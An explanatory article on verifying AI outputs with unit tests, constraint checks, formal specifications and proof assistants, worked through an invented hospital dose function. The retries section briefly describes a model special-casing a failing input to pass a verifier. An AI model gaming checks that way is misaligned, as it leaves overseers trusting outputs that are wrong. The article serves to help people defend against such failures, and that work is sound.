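# Choosing verification tools for AI outputs: unit tests, constraint checks, formal specifications and proof assistants in high-stakes use

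## What it means to verify an AI output, and the tools compared

When an AI system writes a program, a server configuration, a delivery plan or a mathematical proof, someone has to decide whether to act on it. Verification is the part of that decision that a fixed rule can settle. A verifier is a procedure that applies the rule to the output and either accepts or rejects it. Examples include a script that runs a program on twenty inputs and compares the results with a list of expected results, and software that checks a formal proof line by line. A colleague who reads the code and finds it sensible may well be more useful than either, but she is not a verifier in this sense, because nobody can write down the rule she applied or count on a second colleague to apply the same one.

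Four kinds of tool can verify AI outputs mechanically: unit tests, constraint checks, formal specifications with automatic verifiers, and proof assistants. Some of these are already in routine use. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) observes that mathematicians check model-written proofs with a proof assistant such as Lean, and that programmers check model-written code with unit tests. Much of the literature also uses "verifier" for language models that grade other models' answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes such graders and cites a study that got them to approve a response consisting of a single colon. This comparison excludes them because they apply no rule that anyone can inspect.

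### Why checking can be easier than producing

Solving a sudoku involves trying many candidates and rejecting most of them, while checking a finished one only requires reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses the puzzle to illustrate a general difference between solving and checking. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI answer is tolerable if checking it is far easier than finding it. Cook gives the example of differential equations, where textbook methods can look like guesswork but the guess is easy to test. For instance, differentiating y = e^(2x) once shows that it solves y′ = 2y.

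The pattern has plenty of exceptions. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Polynomial-Time Verification*, a university lecture note, gives the example of finding a route between two points that stays within a length limit. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its length, but a computer can find such a route from scratch about as fast, so the proposal saves almost nothing. Checking does become quick with an answer key or a good set of test cases, as Wei notes, though someone has to write the key first.

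Programs are hard to verify because they must work correctly on every input they may ever receive. The halting theorem says that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they eventually stop. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* uses it to show that no procedure can decide, for all programs and starting conditions, whether a program ever reaches a given state, such as being about to recommend a dose above the maximum. Every tool for checking programs therefore has a limitation. A test covers only a few inputs. An automatic verifier covers all of them but sometimes fails to reach an answer. As with the sudoku, a proof assistant's check is mechanical, but whoever supplies the proof has the harder job of finding it, which may take months.

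### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong output, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a correct one. The term "false positive" is best avoided because different communities use it for opposite errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for accepting an incorrect answer, as Gupta and Joshi do. Vendors of tools that scan code for bugs use it for a warning about a bug that does not exist, which is a false rejection. Kaner avoids the ambiguity in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* by using "miss" and "false alarm".

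*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the two errors exactly. Let D(a) mean that the verifier accepts behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that a is right according to an imaginary ground truth that never errs. The verifier is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it makes no false acceptances, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it makes no false rejections. Neither property is enough alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Barr and colleagues also concede that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. Any published error rate therefore compares a verifier with some better check, which has errors of its own.

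Error rates can be large even for simple rules. A checker that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, and another in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses turned out to be correct. In their survey, unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi warn against generalizing this pattern to whole families of tools, because the direction of the error depends on what a checker examines and who built it. Most of these checkers exist to score language models in training, so the percentages are weak evidence about a verifier that a team has built carefully for one program, though such a verifier can still reject correct outputs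 or accept wrong ones.

### The running example: a dose function

The following program and its numbers are invented, and have no clinical standing. A hospital asks an AI system for a function that computes a drug dose from three whole numbers, none of them negative: the patient's weight w in kilograms, a rate k in milligrams per kilogram, and a cap c in milligrams. The function must return the largest multiple of 5 mg that is not above the smaller of w × k and c. The AI system returns this:

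```
def dose(w, k, c):
    raw = w * k
    if raw > c:
        return c
    return raw - raw % 5
```

For a patient of 13 kg at 7 mg per kg, with a cap of 398 mg, the product is 91 and the function correctly returns 90. For a patient of 40 kg at 15 mg per kg, with the same cap, the product is 600, so the cap applies and the function returns 398, but the right answer is 395. The code rounds down only when the product is under the cap, so it errs whenever the product exceeds the cap and the cap is not a multiple of 5.

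The fault is deliberately modest. The code runs without crashing, reads naturally, and never exceeds the cap. A medical function is a fitting example because *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) lists medical dose calculators, along with payment processors and security-sensitive parsers, as code where correctness on untested inputs matters a great deal.

### The specification and the tool that applies it

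To call 398 wrong, one needs a standard. In a test, that standard is the test oracle, the part that says what the right result is. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978, and DevelopSense, a software-testing site, quotes his later list of the forms an oracle can take, among them tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results. For the 13 kg patient, a pharmacist with a pencil could supply the oracle, namely the number 90. (Barr and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole procedure that accepts or rejects.)

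Unlike a hand-calculated value, which covers one input, a specification covers many. A formal specification is one written in a mathematical language. Its usual form goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which uses P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and its postcondition requires that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. For the dose function, the precondition is that w, k and c are whole numbers of zero or more, and the postcondition is the sentence about the largest multiple of 5.

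Writing down a requirement does not check whether the output meets it. Galois, a company that sells formal methods work, gives an example on its *formal methods* page. A short function in a nuclear reactor's monitoring software returns "true" if a temperature is below 2200 and "false" otherwise, and a contract written above the function requires exactly that for every temperature. The contract is only a comment in the source file until a tool reads it and tries to prove that the function conforms. A tester could also use the contract to work out expected results for a few temperatures, and a running system could compare each answer with it. The standard would be the same in all three uses, but the strength of the verdict would differ widely. If the reactor's safe limit were really 2000, the proof would still succeed, because the contract uses the same number as the function.

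A verification tool will still return verdicts when it has almost no specification to check against. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method, in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 solved the 164 short problems of the HumanEval benchmark in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a general statement of what a program should compute. For those programs, Dafny had proved some properties, such as termination, but not that their results were correct in general. Vempaty and colleagues argue that the fault lay in how people read the acceptance rate, since the example in the original team's prompt had no postcondition either.

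Even a serious verification effort can leave one important property out of the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier, which proved 49,280 obligations. In one case the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It separates the specification from the verifier for the same reason and adds a third component, a model of the world in which the system acts. For the dose function, the assumption that the weight arrives in kilograms belongs to that model. A tool that examines only the code can't detect that the ward's scale reports pounds.

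### What a pass establishes

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass establishes only that the code worked on that input. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a guide to software engineering, defines testing as examining a finite set of cases that someone has selected from a usually infinite domain. How much a pass suggests about the remaining inputs depends on how well that person chose the cases, which the test result doesn't show.

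A constraint check tests whether an output obeys stated rules, such as a range, a data type, a required format or a logical condition. De Moura and Bjørner, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, work through a factory schedule in which the tasks of each job must run in order, no machine can handle two tasks at once, and everything must end by a deadline. Each requirement becomes an inequality. For example, the second task's start time must be at least the first task's start time plus the first task's duration. A short program can then check an AI system's proposed schedule by putting its times into the inequalities. The program doesn't need an expected schedule for comparison, but a pass shows only that this schedule obeys the rules someone wrote down. A property-based test extends the idea to code by checking a general rule on a program's results for many automatically generated inputs. Livshits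 (2026), in *The Specification Spectrum*, gives the example that no element in a sorted list may exceed the next.

The same inequalities can go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a set of logical formulas all true. The "theories" are those of arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data that the formulas describe. Given the factory's rules and no schedule, the solver searches for start times that work. De Moura and Bjørner describe how verification tools instead have the solver search for values that break a claim. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it shows that there are none, the claim holds for all values.

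An automatic verifier such as Dafny, SPARK or Verus (a tool for Rust) turns code and its specification into formulas and sends them to a solver. A pass establishes that the code meets the stated specification on every input the precondition permits. In the reactor example, a tester would try a handful of temperatures around 2200, whereas the verifier treats the temperature as an unknown and covers every value. The program could still do anything on inputs the precondition excludes, so a pass gives no protection if the rest of the system supplies them.

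In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof, and the kernel, a small part of the software, makes the final check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a pass means that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them, and Lean records which ones each proof depends on (Lean Language Reference, *Axioms*). The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers this a good trade-off. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages and few people can audit it, but the theorem is short, and with a proof in Lean a person would only have to check that the formal statement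 says the same thing.

Automatic verifiers and proof assistants overlap. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) lists Dafny, Verus, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle together as systems that combine solver automation with proof steps from the user in varying proportions. Dafny users often have to add hints before the solver succeeds, and Lean users hand routine steps to automation. Both kinds of tool can prove facts about programs, and proof assistants such as Lean also handle mathematics that doesn't involve programs.

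### The trusted base

Every pass depends on things the verifier did not check, which make up its trusted base. If any of them is wrong, the pass may not show that the output is correct. For a unit test, the trusted base includes the expected value and the software that runs the test. For an automatic verifier, it includes the specification, the translation into formulas and usually the solver. For a proof assistant, it includes the axioms, the kernel and the formal statement.

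Hoare pointed out in 1969 that a proof about a program holds only if the compiler and hardware conform to the axioms used in the proof, and he used computer arithmetic as an example of how they might not. Whole numbers have no upper limit in mathematics, but a machine may have a largest one, and adding 1 to it can halt the program, leave the value unchanged or wrap round to zero. De Moura and Bjørner give a more modern example of a routine that searches a sorted list by adding two positions and halving the sum. With 32-bit integers and a long enough list, the sum comes out negative and the routine reads outside the list. The routine could still be proved correct if the proof assumed integers of unlimited size.

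Lean proofs can use compiled code for long calculations, which runs much faster than the kernel. This enlarges the trusted base, because according to the manual the proof then also depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler.

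## How much assurance a high-stakes output needs

Some AI outputs need very little checking. If a script that renames holiday photographs fails one time in fifty, its owner loses a few minutes, but a dose function that failed as often would be unusable on a ward. Before choosing a verifier, the hospital has to decide how often it could tolerate a wrong dose, and it can't get that number from the code. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe how engineers would ideally find it for an industrial plant. They would model the whole plant with the computer's failure rate as an unknown, then calculate how low that rate must be for the plant to be safe enough.

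### From stakes to a tolerable error rate

The same calculation works for the dose function, with invented numbers. Suppose the hospital calls the function 50,000 times a year and will accept at most one case of lasting harm every ten years, or 0.1 a year. A pharmacist reviews each dose and stops nine wrong ones in ten. Of the wrong doses that still reach a patient, one in five does harm that nobody can reverse. If p is the chance that a single call returns a wrong dose, the expected number of cases of lasting harm per year is

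50,000 × p × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,000p

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives p = 0.0001, or one wrong dose in 10,000 calls. The limit would be one in 100,000 if there were no pharmacist, or if the pharmacist stayed but the hospital made ten times as many calls.

The pharmacist's success rate is the least reliable number here. She would notice a tenfold overdose, but probably not a dose of 398 mg where the right answer was 395 mg. AI-written code can produce both kinds of error, and a success rate measured on gross errors is a poor guide to how often she would catch subtle ones.

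Littlewood and Strigini report that the most frequently quoted requirement for a critical system in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies so many hours that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also point out that the right measure depends on what the system does. A rate per hour suits a computer that controls something continuously, while a probability of failure per demand suits an emergency shutdown system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. A lower standard can be reasonable if the software replaces something worse. Their example is robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough errors that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

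### What testing without failure can establish

Suppose testers draw inputs at random, in the proportions in which the program will meet them in use, and the program passes on all of them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a simple model in which the program fails on each input with the same probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An upper limit on p comes from asking how high p could be before n straight passes became a one-in-twenty fluke:

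(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and any program with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Showing that the dose function fails at most once in 10,000 calls therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

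Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. That observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs, which would themselves need evidence.

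Ordinary test suites rarely meet the assumptions behind the 3/n bound:

- **The inputs must be representative.** If testers take all 30,000 prescriptions from a children's ward, where w × k seldom reaches the cap, the faulty dose function could pass every test and still fail on adult wards. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another.
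- **The failure rate must stay constant.** Butler and Finelli assume that it does, and note that a changing rate would require even more testing.
- **The oracle must recognise every wrong result.** If the person who wrote the expected values also forgot to round the cap down, the test would accept 398.
- **The program must not change.** After a repair the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

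Hand-picked tests don't support the bound, but they can find faults in far fewer runs than random tests. One test with a large patient and a cap of 398 mg exposes the fault in the dose function. If 2% of real prescriptions trigger the fault, a tester would need about 150 prescriptions chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Why testing fell short for life-critical software

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and had flight-control computers in mind. A failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

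They also considered whether testers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Their fitted trend implied that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

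Both papers conclude that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate reliability at these levels. Littlewood and Strigini add that designers might achieve such reliability but not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed no problem yet qualified. They also warned that even a flawless proof would rest on a formal description that might not match reality. They suggest, as one option, designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it so heavily. They cite a guideline for the UK nuclear industry that barred safety assessments from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

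These conclusions apply only partly to code like the dose function. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. The dose function is faster still, and at a million calls a second, 3 billion calls take 50 minutes. But pharmacists can't work out 3 billion expected doses, so a second program would have to supply them, and it might share the first program's mistakes.

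That risk is well documented. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately tend to fail on the same ones. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for a system of three versions that vote on each answer, run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. An AI system that writes both the dose function and the program that checks it may well misread the same sentence of the requirement both times.

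### How many accepted outputs are wrong

The 3/n bound is about one program that runs many times. A company that has an AI system write a new server configuration for each customer needs to know something else, namely what share of the configurations its verifier accepts are wrong. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

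(1 − c)b / ((1 − c)b + ca)

If 80% of configurations are correct (c = 0.8) and the verifier accepts 95% of correct ones (a = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), then out of 1,000 configurations it accepts 760 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. About 2.6% of the 780 accepted configurations are therefore wrong. A stricter verifier with b = 0.001 and the same a reduces that share to about 0.03%, or one in 3,800.

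The share also depends on how good the AI system is. With a fixed at 0.95, the formula gives:

| Share of outputs that are correct (c) | Accepted outputs that are wrong, b = 0.1 | Accepted outputs that are wrong, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55% | 0.006% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.4% |

Even if a verifier works acceptably on routine tasks, a large share of the outputs it accepts on hard tasks can therefore be wrong. False rejections also increase this share. If the acceptance rate for correct outputs, a, falls by half, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong nearly doubles, because the verifier accepts fewer correct outputs but just as many wrong ones.

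A team can rearrange the formula to find how good a verifier it needs. If it can tolerate one wrong configuration in 10,000 accepted, and c and a are 0.8 and 0.95, then b can be at most about 0.0004. Showing that a verifier is that good is hard. By the same 3/n bound, the team would need to test it on about 7,500 outputs known to be wrong, and it must reject every one. Those outputs must also be typical of the AI system's real mistakes. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the old estimate of b may not apply to it.

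### What retries do to the error rate

Many teams let an AI system try again whenever the verifier rejects its output. On a task that the system can't solve, every attempt is wrong, so each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong output. If the attempts are independent and the verifier accepts each wrong output with probability b, the chance of at least one false acceptance in N attempts is 1 − (1 − b)^N. With b = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. Keeping it near 1% over 100 attempts requires b = 0.0001.

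Retries do the most damage when a batch contains both easy and impossible tasks. Suppose an AI system always solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and never solves the other 200, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, the verifier accepts 760 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones, so about 0.3% of accepted outputs are wrong. With up to 100 attempts per task, it accepts all 800 correct outputs and about 127 wrong ones, so about 14% are wrong. Retries make about 165 more tasks appear complete, but about 125 of those outputs are wrong.

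In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If a model keeps making the same mistake, the verifier will keep rejecting it, which makes a false acceptance less likely. But if the model receives the verifier's error messages, it may adjust its output until it passes, for instance by adding a special case for the one input that failed, which makes a false acceptance more likely. Limiting the number of attempts helps in both cases, as does a second set of checks withheld from the model, provided the team runs it only once, on the output it intends to use.

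### What aviation and industrial safety standards require

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, but their main standard doesn't require developers to prove a numerical error rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the committee behind it, which examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors and decided that none was trustworthy enough. The current version, DO-178C, was published in 2011 by RTCA, a US standards body. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only one, to comply with the regulations. A safety assessment assigns the software a level, with A the most demanding, and the developer should then meet every objective for that level. At level A, testing must also show that each condition in a decision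 can change the outcome by itself.

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, covers mathematical specification and verification. Joyce's talk on the draft, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explained how developers could use formal methods "for credit" towards certification if the result was at least as good as that of the conventional approach. The supplement can add or modify objectives, but the FAA does not allow developers to use it on its own, so a developer with a proof still has to satisfy the rest of DO-178C. EASA also recognises DO-178C and DO-333 in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

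The general standard for industrial equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), up to SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. Another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The 2010 IEC edition also sets requirements for developers' tools, including testing tools, so a verifier also needs some evidence to support its use.

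AI-written code is already used in this kind of equipment. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* (2026) reports a survey by RunSafe Security, a vendor, in which 83% of respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems. Standards bodies have started to respond. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series in preparation, also covers the use of AI to verify them. ISO/IEC closed comments on the series' volume of worked examples in April 2026.

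IEC 61508 is also changing. The draft third edition of its software part, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers AI technologies and any software used to develop a safety system. The IEC registered the final text for formal approval in June 2026. In aviation, the FAA's 2017 circular predates AI coding assistants, but it ties the objectives to the software's level, so a level A program would have to meet the same objectives whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

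## Unit tests: writing them and judging what a pass shows

A unit test of the dose function can be one line long. The tester chooses a weight, a rate and a cap, works out the right dose, and writes a check that the function returns it:

```
assert dose(10, 15, 400) == 150
```

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, splits a test into a prefix that sets up the inputs and runs the code, here the call to `dose`, and an oracle, here the number 150. Code that depends on a database or a network needs a longer prefix, often with a stand-in for the outside service. According to earlier surveys the review cites, writing tests by hand can take more than 15% of development time, which is one reason to have an AI system write the tests as well as the code.

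A tester has to choose the inputs, decide the expected result for each, run the code, and measure how thoroughly the inputs exercised it. Running the code takes milliseconds, but how much a pass shows depends mostly on the other three steps.

### Choosing inputs and fixing expected results

The 3/n bound requires far more random inputs than a pharmacist could check, so unit tests usually use a few carefully chosen inputs. A common method is to group inputs that the requirement treats alike and test one from each group, plus a few at the boundaries. For the dose function, the obvious groups are products below the cap and products above it. For (10, 15, 400), the product is 150, so the right dose is 150 mg. For (40, 15, 400), the product is 600, so the cap applies and the right dose is 400 mg. The function returns the right dose each time, so both tests pass.

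Neither test exposes the fault, because 400 is already a multiple of 5. The requirement contains two rules, one about the cap and one about rounding, and the tester grouped the inputs by the cap alone. Grouping them by both rules gives a better set:

| Inputs (w, k, c) | What they exercise | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 400 | Product under the cap, no rounding needed | 150 | 150 |
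| 13, 7, 398 | Product under the cap, rounding needed | 90 | 90 |
| 40, 15, 400 | Product over the cap, no rounding needed | 400 | 400 |
| 40, 15, 398 | Product over the cap, rounding needed | 395 | **398** |
| 13, 7, 91 | Product equal to the cap | 90 | 90 |
| 1, 10, 3 | Cap smaller than 5 mg | 0 | **3** |

The expected results have to come from the requirement. If the tester instead copies the function's wrong output into the test, the test will pass until someone fixes the code, and then it will fail. Tests that record a program's current behaviour are useful for detecting when a later edit changes it, but they can't show that the behaviour was wrong to begin with.

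Software researchers call the difficulty of knowing the right result the test-oracle problem. A tester can work out the dose function's correct output by hand, but nobody knows the best plan when a program routes 300 delivery vans. Testers can instead check the program's plan against general rules that need no expected result, such as a limit on what each van may carry.

### Statement and branch coverage

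A list of passes doesn't show which parts of the code ran. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that at least one test ran. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produced, so an `if` counts fully only when one test makes its condition true and another makes it false. The dose function has four statements and one decision. The inputs (10, 15, 400) run three statements and take one of the two branches, for 75% statement coverage and 50% branch coverage. Adding (40, 15, 400) brings both figures to 100%, but the fault remains.

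The two measures can come apart. This is a correct version of the function:

```
def dose(w, k, c):
    raw = w * k
    if raw > c:
        raw = c
    return raw - raw % 5
```

In the dose function, the input (40, 15, 400) runs every statement by itself, but it takes only one of the two branches because its product is not under the cap. Branch coverage is therefore stricter than statement coverage. DO-178C's criterion for level A software is stricter still, but only for decisions that combine several conditions. The dose function's one decision has a single condition, so the two inputs that miss the fault would also meet this criterion. The standard's other objectives, such as testing against the requirements, would have to catch the fault.

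Low coverage is useful information, because a statement that no test ran could contain any error. High coverage is much weaker evidence, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. The faulty line `return c` is right for some caps and wrong for others, and running it once with a cap of 400 doesn't reveal this.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code were different. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if its result differs from its result on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `>` to `>=` in the correct version of the dose function never changes the result, so no test could kill that mutant.

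These are six possible mutants of the faulty version:

| Change to the code | Killed by the two original tests | Killed once (13, 7, 91) is added |
|---|---|---|
| `w * k` becomes `w + k` | Yes | Yes |
| `raw > c` becomes `raw < c` | Yes | Yes |
| `return c` becomes `return 0` | Yes | Yes |
| `raw > c` becomes `raw >= c` | No | Yes |
| `raw - raw % 5` becomes `raw + raw % 5` | No | Yes |
| `raw - raw % 5` becomes `raw` | No | Yes |

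The two tests with full branch coverage kill only three of the six mutants. A version that never rounds would pass both tests, a serious gap that the coverage figures did not show. One more test, in which the product equals a cap of 91, raises the score to six out of six.

The function still returns 398 for the 40 kg patient. These mutants all alter existing code, but the fault is a rounding step that the AI system left out. Changing the comparison to `raw > c + 1` would have led the tester to it. That mutant can differ from the original only when the product is exactly one above the cap and the cap is not a multiple of 5. With (57, 7, 398), the product is 399, the original returns 398 and the mutant returns 395. Any test that kills this mutant also exposes the fault, as long as the tester knows that 395 is the right answer. The value of a mutation score therefore depends on both the changes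 the tool makes and the expected results.

### How these measures fare on AI-written faults

Earlier studies of human-written programs generally found that test suites with high mutation scores caught more faults than suites with high coverage. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, repeated the comparison for mistakes that language models make. They gave five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Python tasks from four benchmarks. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the original description and ten from a version with deliberate defects, such as missing or ambiguous details, for a total of 233,300 programs.

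To find the faulty programs, the researchers ran each one and the benchmark's reference solution on the same tests, which included the benchmark's own and extra ones that a model had written to tell the two programs apart. They counted a program as faulty if its results differed from the reference on any test, and 73,785 did. Many of these were easy to expose, and about 16% failed more than 99% of the tests. The researchers discarded the 43,272 programs that failed more than a quarter of the tests, which left 30,513. For each model and task, they then kept only the program that failed the fewest tests, which left 6,066.

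A model then wrote a pool of tests for the faulty programs. To imitate a tester aiming for statement coverage, the researchers drew tests from the pool at random, kept each one that raised the coverage, and stopped when the selection covered as much as the whole pool. They did the same for branch coverage and mutation score, repeating each selection 100 times per program. A suite triggered a fault if at least one of its inputs made the faulty program and the reference return different results. It detected the fault if the expected result in such a test also differed from the faulty program's result. For the dose function, the inputs (40, 15, 398) trigger the fault, but a test that uses them doesn't detect it if the expected result is 398.

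On average, test suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, compared with 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. Detection rates were only about 1 to 2% for all three. Hamidi and colleagues report a marginal advantage for mutation testing in their abstract, but it had the lowest average triggering rate. Mutation testing did best on one benchmark and branch coverage did best on another, with small differences. The researchers suggest that language models make different kinds of mistakes from people, so the artificial faults used in mutation testing may resemble model mistakes less closely than human ones.

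The gap between triggering and detection comes from the expected results. A model that sees faulty code while writing a test tends to treat the code's behaviour as intended. The researchers therefore took the inputs that had triggered faults, hid the code, and had a model write new expected results from the task description. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%. For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, detection didn't change. The paper attributes this to changing only the expected results, not the inputs, but the same was true of the suites that improved, so the difference remains unexplained.

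The 1 to 2% figure is the detection rate for faults that the researchers selected for being hard, not for AI-written faults in general. The faults in the programs they discarded, 59% of the faulty ones, are much easier to trigger. A test with a wrong expected result can still miss them, and the study gives no detection rate for them. The tasks were also small Python functions, and half the attempts started from a defective description. The triggering rates may be more useful to a careful team. Even if every expected result had been correct, the suites would have detected fewer than four in ten of the selected faults, because their inputs didn't trigger the rest.

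### When an AI system writes both the code and the tests

A developer who gets a program from an AI assistant can ask for tests in the same conversation or in a fresh session that contains only the task description. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared the two approaches in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using the same five models on three of the same benchmarks. They kept only faulty programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests, and counted a test as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from the description alone detected about 25%.

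Further comparisons also suggest that the problem lies in the tests' expected results. When a fresh session contained both the description and the faulty code, detection was about 13 percentage points lower than with the description alone, and hardly better than with the code alone. The models seem to have relied on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. With the self-checking method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still found fewer faults. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the lines. Tests from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more of them.

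The hospital should have the tests written before anyone runs the code, in a session that has never contained it, which takes little extra effort. The benefit of separating the two held even when Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions vaguer. A detection rate of 25% still misses three in four faults, so a pharmacist should also check the expected doses. This means reading only a short table of numbers, which is much quicker than reviewing the code.

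She should also look for inputs that are missing from the table. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 sets of AI-written tests for 895 complex Java functions. When a parameter could be true or false, the tests used each value in more than 93% of cases on average. When a parameter could be negative, missing or empty, they used that kind of value in only 23.8%, 34.8% and 38.8% of cases respectively. When the researchers deleted code that handles an error, the tests exposed the deletion only about 10% of the time. The paper notes that human testers also favour ordinary inputs. A tester can correct this with a short checklist: zero, negative, empty, missing, largest allowed, and each way the code can fail.

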